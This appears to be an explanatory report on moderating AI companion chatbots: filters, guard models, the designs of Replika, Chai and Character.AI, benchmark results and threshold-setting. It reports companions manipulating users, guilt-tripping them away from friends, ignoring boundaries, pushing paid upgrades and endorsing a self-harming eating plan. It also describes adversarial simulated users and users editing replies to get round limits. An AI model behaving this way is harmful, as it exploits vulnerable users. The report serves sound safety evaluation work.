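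### Checking the user's message

The quickest check on the user's message is a blocklist, which compares the text with a list of words or phrases. Anyone can see why it triggered. The message contains no obviously alarming word, so it would probably pass. But the blocklist might flag a harmless message such as "This party is killing me". Chub AI relied on a blocklist alone to catch users asking for new CSEA.

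For images, a service can use a more exact list, made up of digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. It converts each uploaded picture into a fingerprint and compares it with those on the list. Character.AI used one such tool, PhotoDNA, on uploads. The method cannot recognise abuse images that are not already on the list, and it does not work on the text of a conversation.

An input classifier can detect phrasing that isn't on any keyword list, but its score depends on how much of the chat the operator gives it. Even a good classifier can't determine what a word like "this" refers to from the latest message alone, but given the previous twenty messages, it might detect that the user has been describing hopelessness all evening. OpenAI goes further with ChatGPT, which uses "safety summaries" to take earlier warning signs into account. The company worked with psychiatrists and psychologists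 on when to create a summary and how long it should influence replies. A summary that lasts too long could make the chatbot treat an old crisis as a current one, and keeping any summary requires the operator to store a sensitive note about the user.

Chai's intent classifier is meant to label what the user wants, which would be hard for this message because the user may not be asking for anything.

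### How a guard model applies a policy

An operator can give a guard model written rules instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled chats. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard all work broadly this way. For each check, the operator's software sends the guard model the rules, some or all of the conversation, and an instruction to judge the latest message or reply. The guard model generates a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The software then handles the message or reply based on that verdict.

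A rule for the jealous partner might read: "Mark a reply as unsafe if the character uses guilt to discourage the user from seeing real people. Jealousy towards other fictional characters is allowed." The operator can change the rule by editing a sentence, without having to relabel its data and train a new classifier. This is a considerable advantage for a small company whose policy is still changing.

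The wording of a filter's instructions affects how well it works. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) used only written instructions to turn ordinary language models into a filter called SHIELD, which looks for five problems, including manipulation and encouraging social isolation. They compared a version that fully defined each problem with one that only named them. Without a filter, 12.9% of the chatbots' replies were inappropriate. Full definitions reduced this to 5.2%, compared with 9% for names alone. But the fuller version also interrupted more of the harmless exchanges, 4.6% instead of 2.4%. The exchanges were short, artificial and labelled by one clinician, so the direction of the trade-off is more informative than the exact rates.

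A guard model may also fail to follow a policy it did not learn in training. When Ben-Zion's team used Llama Guard 4 to run SHIELD, the model detected none of the inappropriate replies. General-purpose rules also fit companions badly. The safety rules published with *Libra* (2025), a guard model for Chinese, include an instruction to "refrain from engaging in moral or ethical debates". A companion that followed this literally could not discuss whether the user had treated a friend fairly.

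The operator also has to check whether a guard model can judge users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. *Kanana Safeguard*, the documentation for a pair of Korean guard models, describes one for harmful content and another for legal risks such as giving professional advice. Only the first was trained to judge both.

Liao and colleagues trained a guard model for companion chatbots. They found the chatbot's first harmful reply in each test conversation that had one. The conversation before that reply became a safe example, and the same conversation with the reply added became an unsafe one, so the guard model could learn the difference between the two. It receives the chat so far plus the latest reply, and returns either "safe" or one of the 13 harm categories from the Replika study. An operator with different categories would probably have to label new examples and train the model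 again.

### Checking the reply

If no filter flags the message, the chatbot might reply, "Then stop trying. Come and rest with me." On its own, this is a tender line from a romantic partner, but it is dangerous as an answer to someone who may be suicidal. A filter that judges the message and the reply separately could pass both, so an output classifier needs at least the preceding message as input. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Anthropic's earlier filters against dangerous requests had a similar weakness because one classifier checked what users asked and another checked the answers in isolation.

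An output check can catch harm that begins with the chatbot, which no input check can do, but it has no effect on what the user has already written. A distressed user who receives a bland, harmless reply will still need help, so an operator has to check both inputs and outputs.

Chai used a reward model on replies from the models it hosted itself. A reward model scores how good a reply is, and an operator can use the scores during training or to choose the best of several drafts. Choosing the best draft does not set a minimum standard, because if every draft is manipulative, the chosen one will be too. If the score also rewards replies that keep people chatting, as many companion companies want, a safer but duller draft could be passed over. Chai told eSafety that it used a "family friendly score" to penalise toxic outputs during fine-tuning, but did not say how much weight the score carried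 against other goals.

Adult content is one of the easier categories to define, but filters for it often failed in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Characters that were not supposed to produce it gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it.

### What happens after a flag

A flag has no effect until the operator's software acts on it. The simplest action is to block the message or reply and show a notice. OpenAI does this automatically when a classifier detects that a ChatGPT reply goes against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. Blocking is predictable, but it gives the user no answer and may seem like a punishment for being honest.

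The system can also discard a flagged reply and generate a new one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a study that protected its participants this way, replacing flagged replies until one passed. The user notices only a slightly longer wait, but each new attempt is another chance for the filter to miss a harmful reply.

Suppose a role-play has become so abusive that half of the model's drafts are harmful, and the filter catches 80% of harmful drafts and never flags a harmless one. If the operator replaces every flagged draft with a fixed notice, the user sees a harmful reply 10% of the time. If the model instead keeps generating until a draft passes, the figure rises to about 17% (0.1 / 0.6), because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful draft to get through. The model also writes an average of 1.7 drafts per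 reply. An operator would do better to allow one or two attempts and then switch to something else.

The system could switch to a scripted reply that people have written and checked in advance. This removes the risk that the model will generate a bad reply, and is easy to justify when the subject is suicide. However, a scripted reply is less convincing as conversation, especially if the user sees it more than once.

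The operator could also bring in a substitute model, as Chai does. This model can respond to what the user wrote, and the operator need not give it the jealous partner's personality or the history that led to the bad reply. However, the chatbot's voice changes abruptly, and the operator has a second model to run and test. The substitute's replies also need checking because it generates its own text.

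Finally, the operator can add a warning and let the conversation continue. SHIELD responds to an inappropriate reply with a message explaining the concern. A warning restricts the user less than a block and is reasonable for a possessive remark, but it would be a very weak response to instructions for self-harm because the user could still read them.

Whatever the operator chooses, it should also keep the flagged reply out of the chat history, where it would influence later replies. Users can cause the same problem by editing the chatbot's replies. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, Character.AI restricted such edits for teenagers when it gave them a separate model, because an edited reply could help them get round the limits.

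### Delay and money

A blocklist adds almost no delay and costs almost nothing to run. A small classifier is also fast. A guard model takes longer because it is a language model that has to process the written policy and the chat each time it checks a message. Long policies and long conversations therefore make each check more expensive.

An input check doesn't have to make the user wait, because the chatbot can start generating a reply while the check runs, although the operator then pays for some replies that it discards. Output checks are harder because most chatbots display a reply as they generate it. The operator can hold the text back until the check finishes, which makes the chatbot seem slow. Alternatively, it can check the text in pieces as it appears and withdraw the reply if a piece fails, but the user may already have read the worst part.

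The price of the check varies widely. OpenAI offers a free moderation service for text and images, while an operator that uses Google's Gemini as a filter pays for each call, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A free service is an obvious starting point for a company with seven employees, but its standard categories, such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, do not cover a companion that discourages the user from seeing friends. UNU reports that Anthropic's earlier filters added about 23% to the cost of computation. Anthropic built those filters to stop determined attackers, so the figure is more of an upper guide than a typical price for a companion app.

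Operators can save money by reusing work the chatbot has already done. While generating a reply, a language model builds internal numerical representations of the conversation, and a small classifier can take these as input. Anthropic has tested this method, along with retraining only the last layers of an existing model, on replies about biological weapons. Character.AI's own Kaiju models have an optional classifier of this kind for users' messages, according to Blockchain News. The method requires access to the model's internals, which operators usually don't have if they rent a model through another company's service.

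Operators can also reserve the more expensive check for difficult cases. In *SafeChat*, Pereira explains that the delivery company DoorDash uses small, fast models for obvious messages and a language model for the rest. In a companion app, the small models could confidently pass an ambiguous message such as "I don't think I can do this any more", and the language model would never check it. The small models should therefore pass only clearly harmless messages, even if this means sending more messages to the language model.

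EmoBay's *Transparency* (2026) describes a two-stage check in a small emotional-support app. The first stage runs on the user's device, with cautious settings so that jokes and idioms do not trigger it. An optional second stage on the company's server handles messages that are unclear or in other languages. Running the first stage on the device reduces server costs and is better for privacy, but its cautious settings will also miss some people who express distress indirectly.

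### Three companies' designs

#### Replika

In 2023 Replika sorted every message from the user or the chatbot into one of five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. It used these labels in training to remove unsuitable replies. During a chat, the labels helped the system choose a suitable answer, which also depended on the user's relationship with their Replika. A romantic message could get a different response from a chatbot acting as a friend than from one acting as a partner.

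When self-harm came up, the system stopped generating text and selected a reply from a collection that staff had prepared. Employees could also write scripts when a controversial subject was in the news, which is much faster than retraining a model. Replika described this as a fallback for when its other methods failed.

Five labels are easy to manage but leave out a lot. The message from the user who left the party could be both romantic and about self-harm, but the system had to choose one label. If the chatbot guilt-tripped the user in reply, the closest label might be "romantic" or even "safe". On its current crisis page, Replika tells people in immediate danger to leave the app and call emergency services, but does not explain how the app filters messages. It is unclear how much of the 2023 design is still in use.

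#### Chai

In 2025, when Chai's intent classifier detected an intention to self-harm or to generate CSEA, a substitute model answered. It refused and condemned CSEA requests. For self-harm, Chai said the model offered "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety also lists Chai among the companies that did not direct such users to help, and its report does not resolve the contradiction.

CHAI's undated *Safety Center* page says the system scans every user message for self-harm content and, when it finds any, refuses to reply or gives a safer answer. It also says that users who express an intention to self-harm see a notice listing crisis services. In July 2026 the company announced "an entirely new AI governance system" in PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026). The press release says the team tested the app by trying to get past its safeguards, but it doesn't give the results or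 describe the new filters.

#### Character.AI

Character.AI reported the most complete set of checks. It used classifiers on all its models' replies, and classifiers or blocklists on all users' messages.

Minors had a separate model with extra safety training, along with stricter classifiers and fewer characters. A service can make a classifier stricter by lowering its threshold for flagging content. The extra false positives are worth accepting to protect younger users, but this works only if the service knows which users are minors.

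The teen design is now mostly out of use. Fortune (2025) reported a ban on under-18s, which had reached Australia by early 2026. But the company's May 2026 guidelines still stated that teenagers used a more conservative model, according to ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*.

### How much of each service the filters covered

eSafety's 2026 report allows a rough comparison of these designs. In October 2025 the regulator sent notices to four companies under Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which set out what the government expects online services to do to protect users. It asked the companies to name every model they used and the tools they applied to each model's training data, inputs and outputs. It then published the percentage of each company's models that had a given check, excluding models that did not need one, such as those that only read text aloud or did moderation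 themselves. The figures are based on the companies' untested answers for July to September 2025.

| Company | Checks on users' messages | Checks on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models | All models in scope |
| Chai | 33% of models; an outside host checked another 11%; none on 22% | 22% of models; none on the 11% that an outside host ran |
| Nomi | New CSEA on 67% of models; self-harm and pornography on 50% | New CSEA on 50% of models; figures for self-harm and pornography conflict |
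| Chub AI | New CSEA on 56% of models, by blocklist only; no checks for self-harm or pornography | None |

Chai's remaining models were out of scope. One of its own models ran on an outside partner's systems, and Chai left the safeguards to that partner, which checked users' messages but not the model's replies. This arrangement can fail even if the partner does everything it agreed to, because an innocent message can still produce a harmful reply.

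The report contradicts itself on how many of Nomi's models had checks on their replies. According to the main text, the company had no self-harm check on 17% of its models and no pornography check on 33%. The notes to the accompanying chart give the same percentages for the models that did have checks. Coverage for self-harm was therefore either 83% or 17%. The main text also specifies that Nomi's primary proprietary model had no pornography check.

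Chub AI told eSafety that it chose models it believed were less likely to generate adult content. This is worthwhile, but the company did not check the models' replies, so it had no way to detect when they produced adult content anyway.

These percentages are shares of models, not conversations. Chai's are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that it had about nine models, each accounting for 11%. If one model lacked a safeguard, the table would show a gap of only 11%, even if most users were talking to that model. A crude blocklist also counts the same as a carefully trained classifier in these figures.

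Wei and colleagues tested platforms from two of the four companies, and the two rank in the same order as in the table. Of the 16 platforms tested, Chub AI had the fifth-highest rate of unsafe answers and Character.AI the third-lowest. Many of the test questions were about topics that eSafety did not ask about, such as fraud and computer security. Even the platform with the lowest rate gave unsafe answers to almost 39% of the questions, so Character.AI's rate was at least as high, despite its filters on every relevant model.

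## Testing whether harmful replies are caught

A filter can run on every reply and still miss most of the harmful ones. Researchers test for this in two ways. In the first, a test user, usually another language model, talks to the chatbot, and the researchers count the chats in which the chatbot says something harmful. In the second, they run a detector (any classifier or guard model that looks for harm) on labeled chats and compare its results with the labels.

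An operator needs to test both the chatbot with simulated users and the detector on its own. If simulated users rarely get a harmful reply, the reason could be that the model seldom produces one or that the filter catches most of them, and the result may not hold when the operator changes the model. A high detector score does not measure how often the chatbot produces harmful replies.

### Simulated users

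The simplest test uses fixed prompts. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) uses 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours and grades whether each answer reinforces the companionship, keeps a boundary or does neither. Fixed prompts are easy to rerun after every update, but they don't change in response to the chatbot's answers, so they may miss a possessive character that behaves well in its first reply.

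In CompanionSafe (October 2026), Liao and colleagues used simulated users who respond to the chatbot. They prepared 1,300 settings, 100 for each of the 13 categories in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, and ran each one as follows.

1. The researchers drew up a user profile from attributes such as age, mood, living situation and number of close friends.
2. GPT-4o wrote a companion character to suit that user, and a two-sentence scenario. The first sentence gave a recent event and the user's reason for turning to the character, and the second gave a conversational move likely to bring out one specific harmful behaviour.
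3. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to apply pressure. The model under test played the character and received no information about the test.
4. Claude Sonnet 5 read the finished chat and judged whether the character had shown the behaviour.

They repeated this for ten models at four lengths, generating a new chat each time, which gave about 51,000 completed chats. The table shows the percentage that were unsafe.

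| Replies per chat | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest average) | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (highest average) | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

A chat counts as unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe, so a longer chat has more chances to fail even if each reply is no more dangerous than the one before. Among the seven-reply chats that failed, 16.4% went wrong at the first reply, about 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. New failures became less common after the third reply, perhaps because the weaker models had already failed by then. A single-question test would still have missed the 83.6% of failures that began after the first reply. Even a seven-reply chat is very short compared with the hours that people spend on Character.AI.

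Even the five safest models did worse on relational harms than on other harms. On average, they were unsafe in 9.5% of chats in the four relational categories and 6.4% in the other nine. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in only 3.8% of chats on average, but in 27% of those designed to provoke infidelity.

The 28.1% figure is also a poor estimate of how often real users meet harmful replies, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. Liao and colleagues tried four models as the simulated user on a smaller set of 130 settings. With GPT-4o mini, 5.1% of chats were unsafe, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18.7% were, so the choice of simulated user alone changed the result more than threefold. They chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures, which makes sense for finding weaknesses.

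People can write the user's side instead. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Clinicians can base role plays on patients they have treated, but they take far longer to write them than a language model would.

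### Tests of deployed products

CompanionSafe tested models without the filters and instructions that an operator adds. Testing a finished product is slower because most companion apps have no interface for researchers' software, but it measures the replies users receive.

In a study published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Wei and colleagues tested 100 popular and 100 randomly selected characters on each of 16 character platforms. They asked each character 50 questions, each in a new chat, and an AI judge rated the answers for safety. The share of unsafe answers ranged from about 39% on LoveScape to 80% on Joyland. Even the safe answers were rarely refusals. Characters with cruel or corrupt personalities scored about 13 percentage points worse than their platform's average, while humble and optimistic ones scored about 10 points better. Wei and colleagues worry that villainous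 characters, beyond being unpleasant as their roles require, also give advice on committing real crimes.

The study took its questions from a general safety benchmark, and its conversations were too short for a relationship to form, so it provides little evidence about relational harm.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika under conditions closer to ordinary use. Juneja and Lomidze wrote nine personas, or simulated users, who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or who belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community, and a clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played each persona on a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Because companion apps can treat new accounts differently from established ones, Gemini began with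 40 neutral exchanges about family, work and hobbies. It then raised risky subjects from a set of 25 scenarios. A second model checked each of the persona's messages and sent back any that sounded out of character.

Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. That total appears to include the neutral opening exchanges, so the rate within the scenarios was higher. The rate varied widely by subject. None of the replies in the four anxiety scenarios was harmful, compared with 62.5% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios and 56.2% when a persona with post-traumatic stress described drinking to cope. Each of these rates comes from only about 32 replies.

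Replika was rarely hostile. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed the persona. When the persona had stated an intention to do something risky, 72% of these supporting or echoing replies were harmful. After one persona described a plan to punish herself for eating, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." A filter for aggressive or explicit language would find nothing to flag in that sentence.

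When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful. Wei and colleagues had ranked Character.AI among the safest of the 16 platforms they tested, but they did not test Replika. Most of their questions were also about other subjects, such as fraud, and a platform that refuses those fairly well can still encourage someone's eating disorder.

GPT-5 classified replies as harmful or harmless. It matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if 15.2% of that sample was harmful too, labeling every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. Juneja and Lomidze's case would be stronger if they had reported how many of the harmful replies GPT-5 found.

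User reviews provide evidence from people who were not trying to provoke harmful replies. Drexel University researchers analysed more than 35,000 Google Play reviews of Replika and found over 800 that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour, according to the university's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* Of these, 22% described Replika repeatedly ignoring the user's boundaries, 13% unwanted requests to exchange photos, and 11% attempts to manipulate the user into paying for an upgrade. The behaviour occurred even when users had set Replika to act as a sibling or mentor.

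About 2% of the reviews mentioned such behaviour, but this doesn't measure the share of users who experienced it, because most users never write a review and those who do are often angry or delighted. The reviews are more useful for deciding what to test, because they describe behaviour that a general safety benchmark would probably omit, such as a companion sending a suggestive photo and then asking for money.

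### Scoring a detector

F1 combines a detector's precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 manipulative replies. A detector flags 50 replies as manipulation and is right about 40 of them, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Its F1 is 53%, below the ordinary average of 60%, because the F1 formula gives a result closer to the lower number. A detector therefore needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

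Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, with each counted equally, so good results in a common category can't obscure poor results in a rare one. If the same detector had an F1 of 20% on disregard, its macro-F1 for the two categories would be about 37%, even if the test set contained a hundred times as many manipulative replies as dismissive ones.

#### CompanionGuard

The second half of CompanionSafe is CompanionGuard, a guard model that Liao and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 examples from the chats that had turned harmful. On another 857 examples, its macro-F1 was 68.3%, compared with 57.2% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 5, and 37.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which used the same written policy as CompanionGuard.

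CompanionGuard did well on control (78%) and infidelity (76%), moderately on manipulation (46%) and badly on disregard (24%), where no other system scored above 13%. This is a serious gap, since disregard was the third most common kind of harm in the chats that Zhang and colleagues collected. Disregard may be hard to detect because a dismissive reply can contain no objectionable words. The labels may also partly explain the low scores, because the judge looked only for the behaviour that each chat was built to provoke. A cold reply in a chat about manipulation would not have counted as disregard.

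When the task is only to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, CompanionGuard's F1 of 77.5% is slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's 78.6%. But the published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that CompanionGuard caught about 390 of the 528 unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones, while Luna caught about 498 and wrongly flagged 241, or 73% of the safe examples. An operator that chose between them by F1 would pick Luna, even though it flagged about 86% of all the examples.

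The same AI judge labeled both the training and test data. It agreed closely with human annotators about whole chats, but any systematic mistake it made would appear in both sets of labels, and CompanionGuard would score higher by learning to repeat it. Each safe example is also the beginning of a chat that later turned harmful, so CompanionGuard never trained on a chat that stayed harmless to the end, even though most of the chats an operator would use it to check would be harmless throughout.

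#### Detectors that nobody trained for companions

Ben-Zion and colleagues ran a smaller test of SHIELD, the filter made from written instructions alone, by giving 100 single prompts to five language models. Ninety prompts covered the five problems SHIELD is designed to detect, and ten were ordinary technical questions. A clinician judged 64 of the 498 usable replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of them, for a recall of 59%, and wrongly flagged 22 other replies, for a precision of 63%. Because only 64 replies were inappropriate, the recall estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 71%.

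Ren and colleagues compared 20 language models on AICompanionBench, their set of labelled Replika chats. Accuracy in choosing among the nine labels ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o, which beat several newer models. Larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason before answering did not consistently help. Manipulation was the hardest category, and no model's precision on it exceeded 75%.

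The models also differed in how often they flagged harmless chats, from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Mistral Medium 3 had perfect precision on "no harm" only because it rarely used the label, applying it to just 48 of the 465 harmless chats. Many of the models' mistakes involved fiction. For example, some models labelled a role-play about escaping from a cult as physical aggression.

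These rates would probably be lower on ordinary chats. Ren and colleagues began with 43,851 excerpts and kept only those that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so several models had already wrongly flagged each harmless chat in the set. The set also excludes harmful chats that most of the screening models missed, which makes recall look better than it would be in live use. However, the published false-positive rates of those six models do not quite fit this account, because they imply that, on average, fewer than three of the models flagged each harmless chat.

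Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, handled labels more carefully. The Microsoft team trained detectors for eight behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. AI judges labelled the 47,062 synthetic replies used for training, but a person labelled the replies used for the final test, so a detector could not raise its score by copying the AI judges' mistakes. The best system, a low-compute classifier that passed likely cases to an AI judge, had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. However, the test relied on a single annotator, and the team left out prompts that asked for role-play, which would exclude much of what happens on a companion app.

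### When the chats are real

Liao and colleagues also ran CompanionGuard, without further training, on two sets of real chats, AICompanionBench and CompanionHarm. Renwen Zhang, lead author on the original taxonomy, released CompanionHarm with colleagues in August 2026. It contains 1,391 dialogues labelled with the same 13 categories.

| Test chats | Number | Share unsafe | F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1 |
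|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionSafe (synthetic) | 857 | 62% | 77.5% | 68.3% |
| AICompanionBench (real) | 2,123 | 78% | 59.3% | 41.5% |
| CompanionHarm (real) | 1,391 | 30% | 42.0% | 19.1% |

On CompanionHarm, the published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught only about 133 of 420 unsafe dialogues, or 32%, compared with 74% of the unsafe examples in its own test. Its accuracy of 73.5% is misleading, because a detector that called every dialogue safe would have been right 70% of the time. It still did better than Llama Guard 3 with the same policy, which had an F1 of 27.5%, so training on synthetic chats helped somewhat.

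F1 is also hard to interpret when the share of unsafe chats changes. A detector that flagged every chat would be unusable in practice, but its F1 would be 88% on AICompanionBench and 46% on CompanionHarm, higher than CompanionGuard's on both. F1 doesn't count the harmless chats a detector correctly leaves unflagged, which would be most of its correct decisions in a live service.

Different rules may explain part of the fall in scores on AICompanionBench. Ren and colleagues' labelling instructions count sexual chat even when the user enjoys it, while Liao and colleagues' definition mainly covers unwanted advances, minors, and explicit or exploitative material. But this cannot explain the result on CompanionHarm, where the categories were the same and the scores were worse. A more likely cause is that real users write differently from a language model told to bring up a particular harm within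 seven messages.

Both sets of real chats come from Replika conversations that people chose to post on Reddit, often as short screenshots without the weeks of conversation before them. A detector could do well on these chats and still miss the dull, repetitive discouragement that nobody would bother to post.

Donated chats avoid some of this. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, used complete chat histories shared by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least three people labelled each history for signs that the user relied too heavily on the companion, such as letting it decide whether their feelings were justified. The results therefore don't measure how well a filter would catch harmful replies, but they show how scattered the evidence is in real conversations. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63% of the chats but in only about 10% of users'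 messages, and five chats contained 61% of those messages.

Open-weight language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours with an F1 of at least 70%, which the researchers considered satisfactory. The models never detected the two rarest behaviours, which occurred five times and once. They scored 100% on one behaviour, but that score came from seven examples in four chats. Nguyen and colleagues tried many combinations of model and instructions on the same chats and reported the best one for each behaviour, which favours results that were high by chance. They fixed the test sets at one positive example for every four negative ones and warn that precision would be lower in normal use.

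Donation has its own bias, since people may withhold their most embarrassing or distressing chats. The researchers also removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which would have been among the most useful to an operator whose users mostly write fiction.

### A test plan for an operator

An operator should turn each rule in its own policy into concrete behaviours that a tester can recognise, as Liao and colleagues did. If the policy lets adults read about murder but forbids guilt-tripping, a general safety benchmark will count the permitted descriptions of murder as failures and won't test for guilt-tripping. The operator should also decide in advance what result would delay a release, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a bad score once the new version is ready.

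The simulated users should talk to the finished product, with its real characters, memory and filters. The operator, unlike outside researchers, can then repeat the test with the filters off to find out how many harmful replies the filters stop and how many the model avoids by itself. Some users should push hard for harmful replies, and others should behave like ordinary customers, including people who want dark stories or have had a bad day. More than one model should play the users, because the choice of model affected the CompanionSafe results so much. The chats should be much longer than seven replies, and some should use accounts with weeks of history.

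A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so one test run without harmful replies is weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent test chats produce no harmful reply, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. On a service with millions of daily chats, a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of chats with a harmful reply every day.

To test the detector, the operator needs real chats from its own service, with users' consent or another lawful basis for reading them. At least two people should label each chat without seeing the detector's output. The training data should exclude these chats and any others from the same users, or the detector may score well by recognising how someone writes. The results should give precision, recall and the number of examples for every category, because a single macro-F1 score would not show that the detector is nearly useless for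 disregard.

Reviewers also have to read chats that the detector did not flag. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on outside collections of chats, they checked flagged replies by hand, so they could estimate precision but not recall. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 chats, and reviewers find that 400 are harmful. They then read a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find two more harmful chats. That suggests about 198 missed cases and a recall of 67%, but with only two cases found, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 94%. Drawing more of the sample from chats that scored just below the threshold would narrow this range without adding to the number of chats reviewed, as long as the operator corrects for the uneven sampling.

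Finally, the operator should keep a collection of past failures, including confirmed user reports, bad reviews and incidents at other companies, and replay them whenever the model, system prompt or filter changes. *RealHarm*, by Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, applied a similar test to publicly reported failures of AI products and found that existing safeguards would have left a significant gap in protection. Passing such a test shows only that known failures have not returned, so the operator should add new cases as users report them.

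## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of blocking too much

An operator learns from its tests how many harmful cases a detector catches at each threshold and how many harmless ones it flags. To choose a threshold, the operator also has to know how common the harm is on the live service and what the system will do to the people it flags.

### A million users in one week

The most useful public figure on suicidal conversations comes from a general assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that this estimate could change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has no new figure.

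If a companion app has a million weekly users and the same rate, 1,500 users show these signs and 998,500 do not. The table compares two settings of an imaginary detector, with illustrative error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of the 998,500 that the detector flags by mistake.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
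| People correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| People at risk missed | 150 | 450 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 12% | 51% |

At the lower threshold, the operator reaches 300 more people at risk but wrongly flags almost 9,000 others, or 30 for each additional person reached. Only about 3% of the additional flags are correct, far below the 12% average. The 3% is the figure to use when deciding whether to lower the threshold, because the detector would flag the other 1,050 people at either setting.

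A companion app may have a higher rate of at-risk users than ChatGPT. If the rate were 0.5%, precision at the lower threshold would be 31%. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which describes a crisis filter from the health company Verily, includes projected precision for three guard models at a range of crisis rates. This is more useful than a single score because operators can look up the rate closest to their own.

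Some categories of behavior could be far more common on one product than on another. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, while Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63% of donated companion chats. The definitions and samples differ, but a filter for attachment on a companion app could easily flag a large share of its ordinary customers.

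The base rate is also difficult to estimate because false positives inflate the estimate. If the detector at the higher threshold flagged 0.15% of an app's users, about two-thirds of those flags would be false, and the true rate would be 0.07%. OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind its estimate.

Missed cases are harder still to count. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 without knowing what the automated systems had decided. Finding no missed cases in a sample of that size would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below 0.5%. In the example above, the detector misses 0.015% of all users at the lower threshold and 0.045% at the higher one, so a random sample of 600 users would be far too small to distinguish the two settings.

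The operator also has to check whether an error rate applies to users or to messages. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a typical user sends 100 messages a week. If the errors were independent, about 10% of harmless users would get at least one false flag in a given week. To keep that share to 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless message in 10,000.

In practice, the errors cluster among certain users. Someone writing a war story will set off the filter repeatedly, while someone who chats about gardening may never trigger it. As a result, fewer people are affected, but each is affected more. A rule that suspends accounts after three flags could punish people for the kind of fiction they like.

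### What the flag triggers

The right threshold depends on how much good the system's response does when the flag is correct and how much harm it does when the flag is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is correct, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an operator believes that showing a help line to someone at risk does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary notice does harm. Showing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a flag is correct exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, and even the additional flags at the lower threshold meet that standard. If a response does as much harm to the wrong person as good to the right one, the break-even point rises to 50%. Accuracy at the lower threshold is well below 50%. At the higher threshold it is above 50% on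 average, but probably not for the flags that only just exceed the threshold, which are less likely to be correct.

Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and people will disagree about them. Writing down rough values still makes the operator state how many unnecessary interruptions, or wrongful bans, it would accept to reach one more person.

| What a flag triggers | Cost to someone wrongly flagged | Reasonable threshold |
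|---|---|---|
| Help-line notice | A brief interruption, more irritating each time | Low |
| Blocked or replaced reply | A spoiled scene, or no answer to a painful message | Low for self-harm instructions, higher for dark fiction |
| Suspension or ban | Loss of the companion and its shared history | High, after human review |
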